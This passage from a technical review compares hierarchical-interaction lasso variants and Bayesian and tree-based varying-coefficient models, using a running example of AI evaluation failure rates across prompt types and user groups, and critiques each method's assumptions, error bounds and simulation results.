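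Conversely, if the prompt type added 5 points in both groups, the second group would go from 40% to 45%, an odds ratio of only 1.23. The model would need a modifying effect of about −0.54 to fit this, and the prompt type would look unusually harmless in that group.

The nonzero modifying effects therefore identify the slices that a common shift in log-odds does not explain, which may not be the slices with the largest gaps in failure rate. Evaluators who want to know where users see the most failures should convert the fitted log-odds into failure rates for all 96 cells and compute the gaps from those.

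### What other methods require of the main effects

Several other methods search for interactions with different rules about main effects.

| Method | Main effects an interaction needs | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pliable lasso | The predictor's | Overlapping norms |
| hierNet | Both, or at least one | A cap on the total size of a variable's interactions |
| glinternet | Both | Each interaction enters as a group with its two main effects |
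| uniPairs | None | A separate test of each product |
| uniPairs-2stage | Both, at least one, or none, as the user chooses | Main effects selected in a first stage |

Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2013) introduced hierNet in *A Lasso for Hierarchical Interactions* and proved that its hierarchy holds with probability one. As Echarghaoui and Tibshirani describe it, hierNet splits each main effect into a positive and a negative part, $\beta_j = \beta_j^+ - \beta_j^-$, and requires $\sum_k|\Theta_{jk}| \le \beta_j^+ + \beta_j^-$, where $\Theta_{jk}$ is the interaction of variables $j$ and $k$. Both parts can be large while their difference is small, so here too an effect that reverses sign between slices can enter the model, at an added penalty.

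Glinternet treats user groups and prompt types alike. In a small worked example from Breheny's course notes, it selected six main effects and two interactions, one of which was real. The resulting model was smaller than one that ignored hierarchy and predicted about as well.

Echarghaoui and Tibshirani propose UniPairs, which tests each pair of variables separately. It regresses the outcome on the two variables and their product, and records the product's p-value. It then sorts the p-values, looks for a large gap between neighbouring ones, and keeps the pairs below the gap. A lasso-type fit then selects from the products of these pairs and all the main effects. One version of the gap rule can keep no pairs.

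Echarghaoui and Tibshirani compared the methods on simulated data with 80 to 400 variables, leaving out hierNet because it was too slow. Glinternet found 49% of the true interactions on average, but 71% of those it selected were false, and its models contained an average of 6,158 interactions. With the stricter gap rule, uniPairs found 19% of the true interactions, and on average 20% of those it selected were false. Even in designs where only variables without main effects interacted, glinternet found the largest share of the true terms, counting both main effects and interactions. This is probably because its penalty, like the pliable lasso's, meets the hierarchy requirement by adding main effects to the model.

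In uniPairs-2stage, the hierarchy options limit which pairs the method tests. Under the strict setting, only variables that survive the first stage can form pairs, so if a prompt type's effects cancel on average, the method drops it before testing any products. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani recommend plain uniPairs when analysts expect departures from hierarchy.

Testing one pair at a time can also produce false interactions, because a single real interaction affects the estimates for other pairs. In the running example, prompt type 7 fails 9.8% of the time in user group 1 and about 12.7% of the time in the other groups combined, since those include the bad cell. A regression on group 1, type 7 and their product would therefore show an interaction of −2.9 points where there is none. The true interaction, at 20 points, is much larger and would normally rank first. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani prove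 that if all pairs of normally distributed variables have the same positive correlation, one true interaction makes the population coefficient of every product nonzero. At a correlation of 0.5, the coefficient is 60% of the true one's size for pairs that share a variable with the true pair, and 40% for pairs that share none.

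## Penalties for nested and unequal slices

The pliable lasso applies the same $\lambda$ to every prompt type and user group, although in real evaluations some slices have a hundred times as many items as others. It also treats the slices as a flat list, although many evaluators sort their prompts into categories and subcategories. Several variants of the lasso account for slice size or nesting.

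### Slice size under a common penalty

In the running example, the bad cell has 52 of the 5,000 items, or 1.04%, and a gap of 20 points. Suppose another slice, the prompts over a certain length, has 1,000 items, or 20%, and a gap of 5 points. With squared-error loss, the first column to enter an ordinary lasso is the one with the largest covariance with failure. For a 0/1 column that marks a share $q$ of the items and has gap $g$, the covariance is

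$$q(1-q)\,g$$

The covariance is 0.0021 for the bad cell and 0.0080 for the long prompts, so the long prompts enter at a $\lambda$ nearly four times as high. Multiplying the covariances by 5,000 gives about 10 and 40, the number of failures in each slice beyond what the overall rate predicts. The lasso therefore ranks slices by their excess failures when the columns are raw 0/1 values.

Most analysts standardise the columns first, dividing each by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The covariances become $\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,g$, which is 0.020 for both slices, so they nearly tie. The reason lies in the standard error of a gap, which is $\sigma/\sqrt{Nq(1-q)}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, about 0.3 at a 10% failure rate. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives

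$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,g$$

which is the standardised covariance times a constant that is the same for every slice. Both gaps are a little under five standard errors from zero. The lasso on standardised columns therefore ranks slices by the strength of the evidence that they differ from the rest, and a severe fault in a few items can rank level with a mild fault in many.

An evaluator who wants to rank slices by severity could divide each column by its variance, $q(1-q)$, which leaves the gap itself, 0.20 against 0.05. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, show that this removes the lasso's bias against rare 0/1 features but makes the estimates noisier. Their formula for the chance that a feature enters the model assumes normal noise and uncorrelated columns. Setting the true effect to zero in it gives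 the chance of a false alarm. The table gives this chance with $\lambda$ equal to the bad cell's expected covariance.

| Columns | What the ranking follows | False alarm, 10 items | False alarm, 52 items | False alarm, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw 0/1 | Excess failures | Almost 0 | 0.0002% | 23% |
| Standardised | Strength of evidence | 0.0002% | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| Divided by variance | Size of gap | 3.5% | 0.0002% | Almost 0 |

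If the evaluation has 480 slices of about ten items, a 3.5% chance of a false alarm in each slice means about 17 false alarms. The real number would probably be higher, since failures in such a small slice don't follow a normal distribution. For example, at a true failure rate of 10%, three or more of ten independent items fail 7% of the time.

The scaling also affects the gaps the model reports. On raw columns, the lasso subtracts $\lambda/(q(1-q))$ from each gap. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the bad cell's gap falls from 20 points to about 10, while the gap for long prompts falls from 5 to 4.4.

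Real slices overlap, so their columns are correlated. Larsson and Wallin tested the effect of correlation in a simulation with 500 observations, 1,000 binary features and 20 equal effects, where the share of ones in the 20 relevant features ran from 50% to 99%. Without scaling, the estimate for the 99% feature was always zero, and adding correlation made no visible difference. They also found that standardising the column for a product of two variables, as hierNet and glinternet do, gave the correct model only when the binary variable was close to evenly split, and otherwise shrank the interaction too much.

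### The data shared lasso

Multiplying a column's penalty by a number has the same effect as dividing the column by it, so an evaluator can leave the columns alone and choose a penalty weight for each slice. The data shared lasso does this for separate groups of items. According to *Sparse estimation for case-control studies with multiple subtypes of cases* (2019), two teams proposed it independently. One was Gross and Tibshirani, in 2016. The other was Ollier and Viallon (2015), in *Regression modeling on stratified data with the lasso*, which appeared in a journal in 2017. In the notation used so far, with $k(i)$ for the user group of item $i$, the objective that *Pretraining and the Lasso* (2024) gives is

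$$\frac12\sum_i\Big(y_i-\sum_j x_{ij}\big(\beta_j+\theta_{j,k(i)}\big)\Big)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_j|\beta_j|+\sum_k r_k\sum_j|\theta_{jk}|\Big)$$

A large $r_k$ pulls user group $k$ towards the common model, and a small one lets the group have its own model. No hierarchy constraint ties $\theta_{jk}$ to $\beta_j$. Ollier and Viallon consider such a constraint undesirable here because an effect may exist in only one group, as in the bad cell.

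Their main concern was the choice of baseline group. Prompt type 7 has no effect on the log-odds in seven user groups and an effect of 1.37 in group 3. If the analyst chooses group 3 as the baseline, the model needs a main effect of 1.37 and seven modifying effects of −1.37, while any other baseline needs only one modifying effect. The data shared lasso keeps a modifying effect for all eight groups. This adds one redundant coefficient per prompt type, but the fit uses the combination of coefficients with the smallest penalty, in which the common effect is a weighted median of the groups' effects, pulled towards zero. Ollier and Viallon show the baseline problem on gene activity in cells at eight time points. Most of the methods they tried found that the association between two genes, EGR2 and MYB, was weaker at the first time point than later, but an ordinary lasso with the first time point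 as its baseline found no difference.

The weights $r_k$ must sum to more than 1. Moving $\beta_j$ one unit away from zero adds one unit to the common penalty and removes at most $\sum_k r_k$ from the group penalties. If the sum is below 1, a common effect always raises the total penalty, so the fit splits into separate regressions. *Data Sharing and Resampled LASSO* (2017) reports a default of $1/\sqrt{G}$ for $G$ groups of equal size, which is 0.35 for eight user groups. Ollier and Viallon set the weight in proportion to $\sqrt{n_k/N}$ for a group with $n_k$ items. This matches the default when groups are equal in size and lowers the penalty for small groups.

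With these weights, they prove that the method can identify the right common and modifying effects, under conditions that include independent noise. For the theorem to cover a modifying effect in group $k$, the effect must be at least $\sqrt{N/n_k}$ times as large as the smallest common effect it covers. For 52 items in 5,000 this factor is 9.8, about the ratio of the two effects' standard errors. The theorem also limits how many groups can deviate from each predictor's common effect. With groups of equal size and uncorrelated predictors, the limit is fewer than a third of the groups, or at most two of the eight user groups. If more deviate, extra data won't make the selection reliable.

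The method was still in use in 2026, when *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* applied the same split into shared and condition-specific parts to the links in a network.

### hierNest: slices inside broader categories

Many evaluations have more than one level of slices. Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous readmission prediction with hierarchical effect decomposition and regularization*, published a method for this case in March 2026, called hierNest. They wanted to predict which Medicare patients would die or return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. American hospitals assign each stay to one of several hundred diagnosis groups, which belong to about 25 broad categories such as the circulatory system. For predictor $j$ and diagnosis group $d$ in category $M(d)$, the coefficient is

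$$\beta_{dj}=\mu_j+\eta_j^{M(d)}+\delta_{dj}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the common effect, $\eta_j^{M(d)}$ the addition for the broad category and $\delta_{dj}$ the addition for the specific group. In an AI evaluation, the predictor might be prompt length, the category medical questions and the slice questions about drug doses. If length adds 0.2 to the log-odds of failure everywhere, another 0.3 on medical questions and another 0.5 on dose questions, its coefficient is 1.0 for dose questions, 0.5 for other medical questions and 0.2 for everything else.

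The loss is the logistic negative log-likelihood, as in the first lasso formula for graded items. Jiang and colleagues fit the model by copying each predictor's column. They keep the original and add one copy for each category and one for each diagnosis group, with zeros in the rows outside that category or group. They offer two penalties for the resulting coefficients.

The first is a weighted lasso, which standard software can fit:

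$$\lambda\sum_j\Big\{|\mu_j|+\sum_M\Big(w_M|\eta_j^M|+\sum_{d\in M}w_d|\delta_{dj}|\Big)\Big\},\qquad w_d=\Big(\frac{N}{n_d}\Big)^{1/4}$$

Here $n_d$ is the number of records in the diagnosis group, and $w_M$ is defined the same way, using the number in the category. A slice with 52 of 5,000 items gets a weight of $96.2^{1/4}$, or about 3.1, so its coefficient is penalized about three times as heavily as a common effect. With a square root, the weight would be 9.8. Jiang and colleagues describe Ollier and Viallon as using square-root weights, and say that the fourth root gave more stable results.

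But the weight in Ollier and Viallon is the square root of the inverse ratio, $\sqrt{52/5000}$, or about 0.10. Their method therefore penalizes effects in small slices less than the common effect, while hierNest penalizes them more. In the earlier theorem, an effect in the small slice has to be 9.8 times as large because of the noise, even though the penalty there is light. Under hierNest's weights, if the columns are uncorrelated, the effect in the 52-item slice has to be about 300 times as large as the smallest common effect that enters the model. If the software first rescales all the columns to equal length, the factor is about 31.

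The second penalty is an overlapping group lasso. Let $\theta_j$ contain all the coefficients of predictor $j$, and $\theta_j^M$ the coefficients for category $M$ and the diagnosis groups inside it. The penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_j\Big\{\|\theta_j\|_2+\sum_M\Big(\alpha_1\|\theta_j^M\|_2+\alpha_2\|\theta_j^M\|_1\Big)\Big\}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. It has no sample-size weights. The first norm can remove a predictor altogether, the second can remove all of its effects within one category, and the absolute values can remove single effects. Jiang and colleagues prefer this version because the plain lasso can select an effect for a diagnosis group when the common effect is zero, which they expect to produce many false positives.

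Like a main effect in the pliable lasso, the common effect $\mu_j$ can be zero only if all the effects below it are zero, because it appears only in the first norm. The paper states that the same is true of the category effect $\eta_j^M$, but the penalty also includes the absolute value of $\eta_j^M$. This gives the penalty a corner at $\eta_j^M = 0$, so the category effect can stay at zero while the groups below it have effects. The penalty encourages the hierarchy at that level without enforcing it.

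### How well hierNest predicts

Jiang and colleagues simulated 40 groups in 10 categories, with 60 predictors and 30 to 200 records per group. They scored each method by its AUROC, averaged over the groups. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random record with the outcome than to a random record without it. When category effects were a fifth of their full size, the overlapping version did best at every group size. At full size, it did best with 30 or 50 records per group, and an existing sparse-group lasso caught up as the groups grew. At 200 records per group, all the penalised regressions performed about equally. The results for the worst group were similar.

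The simulated data suit the method because a group can have its own effect only if its category does. Even so, the weighted lasso did no better than an ordinary lasso with the same predictors. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the high weights, which removed most of the effects below the common level, as one would expect from the factors of 31 and 300.

The Medicare data contain 66,885 hospital stays, 3,291 predictors and 536 diagnosis groups, and 17% of the stays ended in readmission or death within 30 days. With the intercept and all the copies, the model has 1,846,812 parameters. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 1,378 stays at a separate hospital and, in a second split, on the 13,016 stays from 2020. The overlapping version had the highest average AUROC across categories in both tests, ahead of ordinary lassos and a random forest. Its lead was slight on the 2020 data and larger at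 the separate hospital, but the hospital test averaged only 57 stays per category, or about ten readmissions or deaths at a 17% event rate. With so few events, a category's AUROC could easily change by more than the difference between methods.

The final model is less useful as a list of slices. It kept 168 predictors, 53 of which have the same effect everywhere. The other 115 have 257 category effects and 12,691 diagnosis-group effects between them. Neither the simulations nor the application measured how many selected effects were real.

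Only 10 of the 24 categories received effects of their own, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that the other 14 share one risk model. Category size could also explain the pattern. Six of the seven categories with more than 4,000 stays have their own effects, compared with two of the 13 with fewer than 1,000. (The 13 include one category that is missing from their table of sizes but must have about 480 stays for the total to be right.) A penalised model would produce this pattern even if all the categories differed equally, because only the large ones have enough data to reveal the difference. A missing effect in a small slice is therefore not evidence that the system behaves normally there.

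### svReg and the sparse-group pliable lasso

Variables can also form groups without being nested. If the modifiers are user group and language, user group takes eight 0/1 columns and language takes five, but an evaluator may want to know whether language matters at all before asking which language. The pliable lasso puts one norm around all 13 columns. Kim, Mueller and Garcia (2020), in *SVREG*, give each modifier its own norm. They developed their method, svReg, to study how brain tissue loss affects movement in Huntington's disease. They put the volumes of 50 brain regions into 34 groups because some measurements are almost interchangeable. For example, the volumes of the left and right caudate nucleus have a correlation of 0.94.

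In August 2026, Davoudabadi and colleagues introduced the sparse-group pliable lasso, which adds two terms to svReg, a method they call the group pliable lasso. The table lists the terms in each penalty, where $\ell$ denotes a group of predictors and $g$ denotes a group of modifier columns.

| Term | What it can set to zero | Pliable lasso | svReg | Sparse-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\|(\beta_\ell,\theta_\ell)\|_2$ | A whole group of predictors | No | Yes | Yes |
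| $\|(\beta_j,\theta_j)\|_2$ | One predictor and its modifying effects | Yes | No | Yes |
| $\|\theta_j\|_2$ | All modifying effects of one predictor | Yes | No | No |
| $\|\theta_{\ell g}\|_2$ | One modifier's effects on a predictor group | No | Yes | Yes |
| $\lvert\theta_{jk}\rvert$ | One modifying effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $\lvert\beta_j\rvert$ | One main effect | No | No | Yes |

Both newer methods weight their norms by the square root of the number of columns in a group. These weights don't depend on the number of items, so a language with 6 items gets the same weight as one with 600. How the methods treat small slices still depends on how the columns are scaled.

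Kim and colleagues simulated 100 observations with 50 predictors and 20 modifiers, half of them categorical. The pliable lasso and svReg both found all the relevant variables, but 81% of the variables the pliable lasso selected were irrelevant, as were 75% of those svReg selected. The share was also slightly lower for svReg with correlated groups of predictors (79% against 81%) and with no groups (73% against 78%).

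Some of that improvement may come from an error in the printed svReg algorithm. The algorithm repeats the mistake in the pliable lasso preprint's zero check, so it excludes some variables that belong in the model. Kim and colleagues credit svReg's better selection to this screening step. Davoudabadi and colleagues also had to correct the public svReg software in several places before it gave stable results on their data.

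### Precision, recall and broken hierarchy

Davoudabadi and colleagues compared the three methods on 50 simulated datasets, each with 300 observations, 12 predictors and 6 modifiers. Five main effects and 8 of the 72 possible modifying effects were nonzero, and these real effects followed the groups given to the methods. All three methods found every real effect (100% recall), but they differed in precision, the share of selected effects that are real.

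| Method | Precision, main effects | Precision, modifying effects | Squared error, modifying effects | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pliable lasso | 66% | 49% | 0.004 | 0.748 |
| svReg | 50% | 31% | 0.004 | 0.764 |
| Sparse-group pliable lasso | 63% | 23% | 0.002 | 0.725 |

The sparse-group version had the least accurate main-effect estimates of the three, with a squared error of 0.010, against 0.004 for the pliable lasso and 0.006 for svReg. For modifying effects, its estimates were the most accurate but its selection was the least accurate. A precision of 23% with 8 real effects means that it selected roughly 35 of the 72 candidates, about 27 of them false. (The discussion in the same paper gives even lower precisions, 46% for main effects and 16% for modifying effects.) The group norms, which tend to admit whole blocks of effects at once, seem to have hurt selection even though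 the data were built to suit them. When Davoudabadi and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, which moves weight from the norms to the absolute values, the $F_1$ score for modifying effects, a combined measure of precision and recall, rose from 0.23 to 0.51, and prediction also improved.

In real data the groups may also be wrong. Davoudabadi and colleagues grouped 500 genes by chromosome in tumour samples from 75 patients. The plain pliable lasso had the lowest cross-validation error, 0.36, followed by svReg with 0.39 and the sparse-group version with 0.43, although these differences are small relative to the variation between folds. A benchmark's taxonomy could fail in the same way, since it sorts prompts by subject and a system may fail because of length or format.

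The term $|\beta_j|$ also weakens the hierarchy constraint. In svReg, a main effect inside an active group is almost always nonzero, whereas the sparse-group version can set it to zero and keep its modifying effects. When the hierarchy matters, Davoudabadi and colleagues recommend the one-standard-error rule, which takes the largest $\lambda$ whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the minimum.

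That rule didn't preserve the hierarchy in their own application, a study of gut bacteria, diet and Parkinson's disease in 168 people. The model has 162 modifying effects across 11 types of bacteria, but only 6 of those types have main effects, and one of those main effects is 0.00003. The model's log-loss on the training data is 0.633, compared with 0.685 for predicting the same probability for everyone, and such a small improvement is weak support for 162 separate findings.

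A modifying effect is easy to misread on its own, because a slice's coefficient is the sum of the main and modifying effects. In the same study, *Fusicatenibacter* has the largest main effect of any bacterium, −0.268, and the ratio of protein to carbohydrate in the diet has a modifying effect of +0.065 on it. The coefficient is therefore −0.203 in someone whose ratio is one standard deviation above average, which is a weaker protective association. Davoudabadi and colleagues instead interpret the modifying effect as a stronger protective association in people who eat more protein.

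### What the error bound covers

Davoudabadi and colleagues also prove a bound on the estimation error of the sparse-group pliable lasso. Suppose $s$ of the $p$ predictors have any effect, there are $K$ modifiers, and the noise is independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2$. If $\lambda$ is a large enough multiple of $\sigma\sqrt{\log(p(1+K))/N}$, then with probability at least $1-2/(p(1+K))$,

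$$\|\hat\beta-\beta\|_2^2+\|\hat\Theta-\Theta\|_2^2\;\le\;C\,\frac{\sigma^2\,s\,(1+K)\log\big(p(1+K)\big)}{N\,\phi^4}$$

Here $\Theta$ contains all the modifying effects and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The number $\phi$ measures how well the data separate the columns. For every error vector $\delta$ needed in the proof, the resulting mean squared prediction error must be at least $\phi^2$ times the squared length of the part of $\delta$ for relevant predictors. The theorem also assumes that the errors on irrelevant predictors are not too large compared with those on relevant ones.

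For the running example, treated as a linear model, $p=12$, $K=8$, $s=1$, $\sigma^2=0.09$ and $N=5{,}000$. Leaving out $C$ and $\phi$, the right side is 0.00076, which corresponds to a total error of about 0.028. However, $\phi^2$ can't exceed the mean square of any relevant predictor's column, which is 0.0104 for the bad cell's raw 0/1 column. Dividing by $\phi^4$ therefore multiplies the bound by at least 9,200, to about 7, which is too large to be useful for an effect of 0.2. Rescaling the columns to equal length can bring $\phi$ close to 1, but an error of 0.028 in the rescaled coefficient is an error of 27 percentage points in the cell's failure rate, which is larger than the gap itself.

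The bound also limits only the total error, so it allows any number of small false effects. Its proof does not cover outcomes of 0 and 1, and the proof assumes independent noise, which repeated responses to one prompt do not have. If the five responses to each prompt always agreed, the evaluation would contain only 1,000 independent outcomes, and the bound would be five times as large.

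## Bayesian and tree-based varying-coefficient models

A lasso fit estimates each modifying effect as zero or as a single nonzero number, without indicating how close the choice between them was. A Bayesian version of the model replaces the penalty with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the coefficients before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the item log gives a posterior distribution, from which the evaluator can compute the probability that a modifying effect is nonzero and an interval for its size.

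### One small gap and one large gap

The prior closest to the idea of selection is the spike-and-slab. It sets an effect to exactly zero with probability $1-\pi$ (the spike) and otherwise draws it from a wide distribution (the slab), here a normal with standard deviation $v$. If a slice has an observed gap $b$ with standard error $s$, the posterior odds that its true gap is nonzero are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+v^2}}\;\exp\!\Big[\frac{b^2}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{s^2}-\frac{1}{s^2+v^2}\Big)\Big]$$

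The horseshoe prior draws each effect from $\text{Normal}(0,\tau^2\nu_k^2)$, with no spike. The global scale $\tau$ is small and shrinks all effects towards zero, while the local scales $\nu_k$ have a heavy-tailed distribution that lets a few effects stay large. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, describe such global-local priors as continuous versions of the spike-and-slab.

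Suppose two of the 96 cells in the running example have observed gaps of 5 and 20 points, each with a standard error of 4.2 points. The table's assumptions are one real effect in 96, a slab with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a lasso threshold of 10 points.

| Method | Estimate for the 5-point gap | Estimate for the 20-point gap | Probability of a nonzero gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0 | 10 | Not given |
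| Spike-and-slab | 0.03 | 18.4 | 0.5% and 99% |
| Horseshoe | 0.04 | 17.3 | Not given |

The lasso subtracts the same 10 points from both gaps. A lower threshold would keep more of the large gap but select more ordinary cells by chance, and even at 10 points it would select one or two. The spike-and-slab and horseshoe priors remove almost all of the small gap and leave the large one nearly intact. If the large gap is real, the spike-and-slab gives it a 95% interval of about 11 to 26 points. The horseshoe also gives intervals, but it never sets an effect to exactly zero, so the evaluator has to choose a cutoff.

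### PliableBVS

*PliableBVS*, from June 2026, puts spike-and-slab priors on the pliable lasso's coefficients. With $\delta_0$ for a value of exactly zero, the priors are

$$\beta_j\sim\rho\,\delta_0+(1-\rho)\,\text{Normal}(0,\tau_{\beta_j}^2\sigma^2)$$

$$\theta_{jk}\mid\beta_j\neq0\;\sim\;\zeta\,\delta_0+(1-\zeta)\,\text{Normal}(0,\tau_{\theta_{jk}}^2\sigma^2)$$

The second line applies only when a predictor's main effect is nonzero. Otherwise all of that predictor's modifying effects are zero, so the hierarchy constraint holds exactly. $\beta_7$ must therefore be at least as likely to be nonzero as $\theta_{7,3}$, so a high probability that $\beta_7$ is nonzero is not evidence that prompt type 7 is hard for everyone. The model learns $\rho$ and $\zeta$ from the data. If most effects look like noise, both rise, and every remaining effect needs stronger evidence.

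The method fits the model by Gibbs sampling, which redraws one group of unknowns at a time given the current values of the rest. For binary outcomes, the sampler also draws a weight for each item from a Pólya-gamma distribution, which turns the logistic likelihood into a normal one for that step. The simulations ran 5,000 rounds and discarded the first 2,000. The method estimates the posterior probability that a coefficient is nonzero as the share of the remaining rounds in which it is nonzero, and selects effects with a probability above 0.5. It estimates $\lambda$ by empirical Bayes instead of cross-validation.

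The printed update for $\beta_j$ does not follow from this prior. When $\theta_{jk}$ is nonzero, the prior rules out $\beta_j=0$, but the update subtracts the current modifying effects from the outcome and then tests whether $\beta_j$ explains any of the remainder. In the running example, $\theta_{7,3}$ explains the whole fault, so the update would often set $\beta_7$ to zero, which would force $\theta_{7,3}$ to zero too. A sampler that works this way would understate the probability of a fault confined to one user group. This problem can't show up in the paper's simulations, because every true modifying effect in them belongs to a predictor with a main effect of at least 0.7. An evaluator can test the software for it by planting a fault in one cell of a simulated log.

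The simulations compare PliableBVS with the pliable lasso over 50 repetitions of each setting. The table shows average counts, calculated from the reported rates, for settings with 20 predictors and 4 modifiers, which have 100 possible effects.

| Outcome | True effects | Found by PliableBVS | Found by pliable lasso | False, PliableBVS | False, pliable lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, continuous modifiers | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 24 |
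| Numerical, many weak effects | 18 | 16.4 | 17.9 | 3 | 36 |
| Binary, continuous modifiers | 6 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 7 | 18 |
| Binary, binary modifiers | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 8 | 10 |
| Binary, many weak effects | 18 | 16.6 | 15.7 | 12 | 21 |

The improvement is large for numerical outcomes, although some of it may come from tuning. The pliable lasso used the $\lambda$ with the best cross-validation score, which tends to select too many terms, and the paper did not test a stricter choice.

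PliableBVS's results are weaker for binary outcomes, which matter more for failure logs. Between 36% and 58% of the effects it selected were real. Every selected effect had a posterior probability above 0.5, so well over half should have been real if those probabilities were accurate. The way the outcomes were simulated may partly explain the shortfall. Each outcome was set to 1 whenever its computed probability exceeded 0.5, instead of being drawn at random with that probability, so the data did not follow the logistic model. About half of the outcomes were also ones, a much higher share than in an evaluation with a 10% failure rate.

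### sparseVCBART

PliableBVS still assumes that an effect changes linearly with each modifier. *Fitting sparse high-dimensional varying-coefficient models with Bayesian regression tree ensembles* (Ghosh, Bhogale and Deshpande, 2025) introduces sparseVCBART, which drops that assumption and builds each coefficient function $\beta_j(z)$ from 50 regression trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no splits on the modifiers to sort items into leaves, and each leaf holds a number. An item's coefficient is the sum of the numbers in the leaves it reaches across the 50 trees. The prior keeps the trees small, with a 95% chance of a first split and a 24% chance of another on each resulting branch.

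The method encourages sparsity in both features and modifiers. All the leaves for one feature share a local scale in a horseshoe-type prior, so a scale near zero shrinks that feature's whole coefficient function towards zero. Each feature also has its own probabilities for which modifiers its trees split on, with a prior that favours using only a few modifiers.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the squared error of the coefficient functions shrinks at the rate

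$$r_N^2=\frac{d_0\log p}{N}+\sum_{j}(\log N)\,N^{-2a_j/(2a_j+s_j)}$$

where $d_0$ of the $p$ features have an effect and the sum runs over those features. The function for feature $j$ depends on $s_j$ modifiers and has smoothness $a_j$, which is at most 1. The benefit of sparsity is in the exponent. For 5,000 items and $a_j=1$, the power of $N$ is 0.014 if the function uses 2 modifiers and 0.46 if it uses 20.

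A second theorem shows that the trees eventually stop splitting on irrelevant modifiers. Both results assume independent normal noise and modifiers that fill their range fairly evenly. They also require the number of modifiers to grow more slowly than $\log N$, which is 8.5 for 5,000 items, although the abstract describes the method as suited to more modifiers than observations. The theory in *VCBART*, the method's predecessor, allows for dependent noise.

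The experiments used 1,000 training observations and 20 modifiers. With three features, all of which had effects, sparseVCBART and VCBART performed about equally. With 50 features, of which only three had effects, sparseVCBART had a much smaller error and took 2.9 minutes, compared with 4.1 for VCBART. However, its intervals were too narrow. In a rerun of the three-feature experiment, its nominal 95% intervals for the coefficients contained the true value 88% of the time with 50 trees and 92% with 100.

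Ghosh and colleagues also reanalysed a canvassing experiment that tested two kinds of conversation meant to reduce prejudice against immigrants. They added 18 columns of noise, and the local scales clearly separated the two real treatments from all 18. The choice of modifiers looks less reliable. For the full conversation, the model selected views on health care for immigrants, food stamps and gun laws, and conservative ideology. For the shortened version, it selected views on the economy, schooling for undocumented children and a measure of support for social hierarchy. The two lists share no modifiers, although the original study found the conversations similarly effective. Political attitudes are correlated, so the model can easily select one in place of another, and the same could happen with user group, language and region in an item log.

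### When trees find more, and what they cost

Suppose a prompt type raises the failure rate by 20 percentage points for conversations in the middle third by length and has no effect on shorter or longer ones. The best-fitting straight line for this effect against length is flat at 6.7 points, so a linear model would show no change in the effect with length. A tree can isolate the middle third with two splits on length.

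Trees also find effects that depend on a combination of modifiers. Suppose prompt type 7 fails 20 points more often only for user group 3 writing in one of five languages. If the groups and languages are equally common, a model that adds a group effect to a language effect estimates an excess of 6 points for that combination and a false excess of 3.5 points for group 3 in each of the other four languages. A tree can isolate the combination, but the log has only about 10 prompt-type-7 items for it, too few to clearly distinguish the gap from chance.

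With user groups as the only modifier, trees gain nothing in flexibility, because one coefficient per group already fits any pattern.

The drawback of sparseVCBART is that its output is hard to read. With 12 prompt types and an intercept, it would use 650 trees, none of which describes a slice on its own. Ghosh and colleagues summarise them by fitting one shallow tree to the average estimated coefficients. This tree can be read as a list of slices, but it gives no measure of uncertainty for its splits. To get an interval for a slice, the evaluator can average the coefficient over the slice's items in each posterior draw and look at how much the averages vary.

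sparseVCBART currently handles only numerical outcomes with normal noise. Ghosh and colleagues leave a logistic version to future work.

### A comparison on simulated survey choices

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two profiles with randomly assigned attributes, such as two immigration applicants. Researchers often ask whether an attribute matters more to some respondents or in some contexts. This is the same question as whether a prompt type is harder for some user groups. Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments*, simulated such data to compare methods for finding these interactions.

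Each simulation had 2,000 respondents who made 8 choices each. Nine attributes and one context variable gave 41 possible main effects and 164 possible interactions. Wang and colleagues set between 50% and 95% of them to zero, drew the others with magnitudes between 0.1 and 1, and reversed 15% of the choices at random. They tested ten combinations of sparsity levels and repeated each 15 times.

They tested hierNet and ordinary linear regression, running the regression without correction, with a Bonferroni correction (which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests), and with adaptive shrinkage. They also tested LassoPlus, a Bayesian method with lasso-like priors and no hierarchy constraint, and their own method, DiPCE, which trains a neural network to predict choices and calculates the effects from differences between the network's average predictions. When 50% to 80% of the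 interactions were zero, the methods ranked as follows, with 1 for the lowest error rate.

| Method | False positives | Missed interactions |
|---|---|---|
| LassoPlus | 1 | 5 |
| Linear regression, Bonferroni | 2 | 4 |
| DiPCE | 3 | 3 |
| hierNet | 4 | 6 |
| Linear regression, adaptive shrinkage | 5 | 2 |
| Linear regression, uncorrected | 6 | 1 |

The rankings are almost opposite, so most methods differ mainly in how cautious they are. The exception is hierNet, which did worse than three other methods on both counts. Yet it was among the best at predicting choices, as the pliable lasso often was in its own tests. When 95% of the interactions were zero, nearly all the methods had few false positives, but all missed more of the real effects.

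Wang and colleagues favour DiPCE and the Bonferroni version for their balance of the two errors. The Bonferroni version's result is useful to an evaluator because the method requires no special software. The DiPCE result needs checking because the network predicted more than 85% of new choices correctly, which no method should do when 15% of choices are reversed at random. Either the test choices lacked the reversals or some information from the test choices leaked into training.

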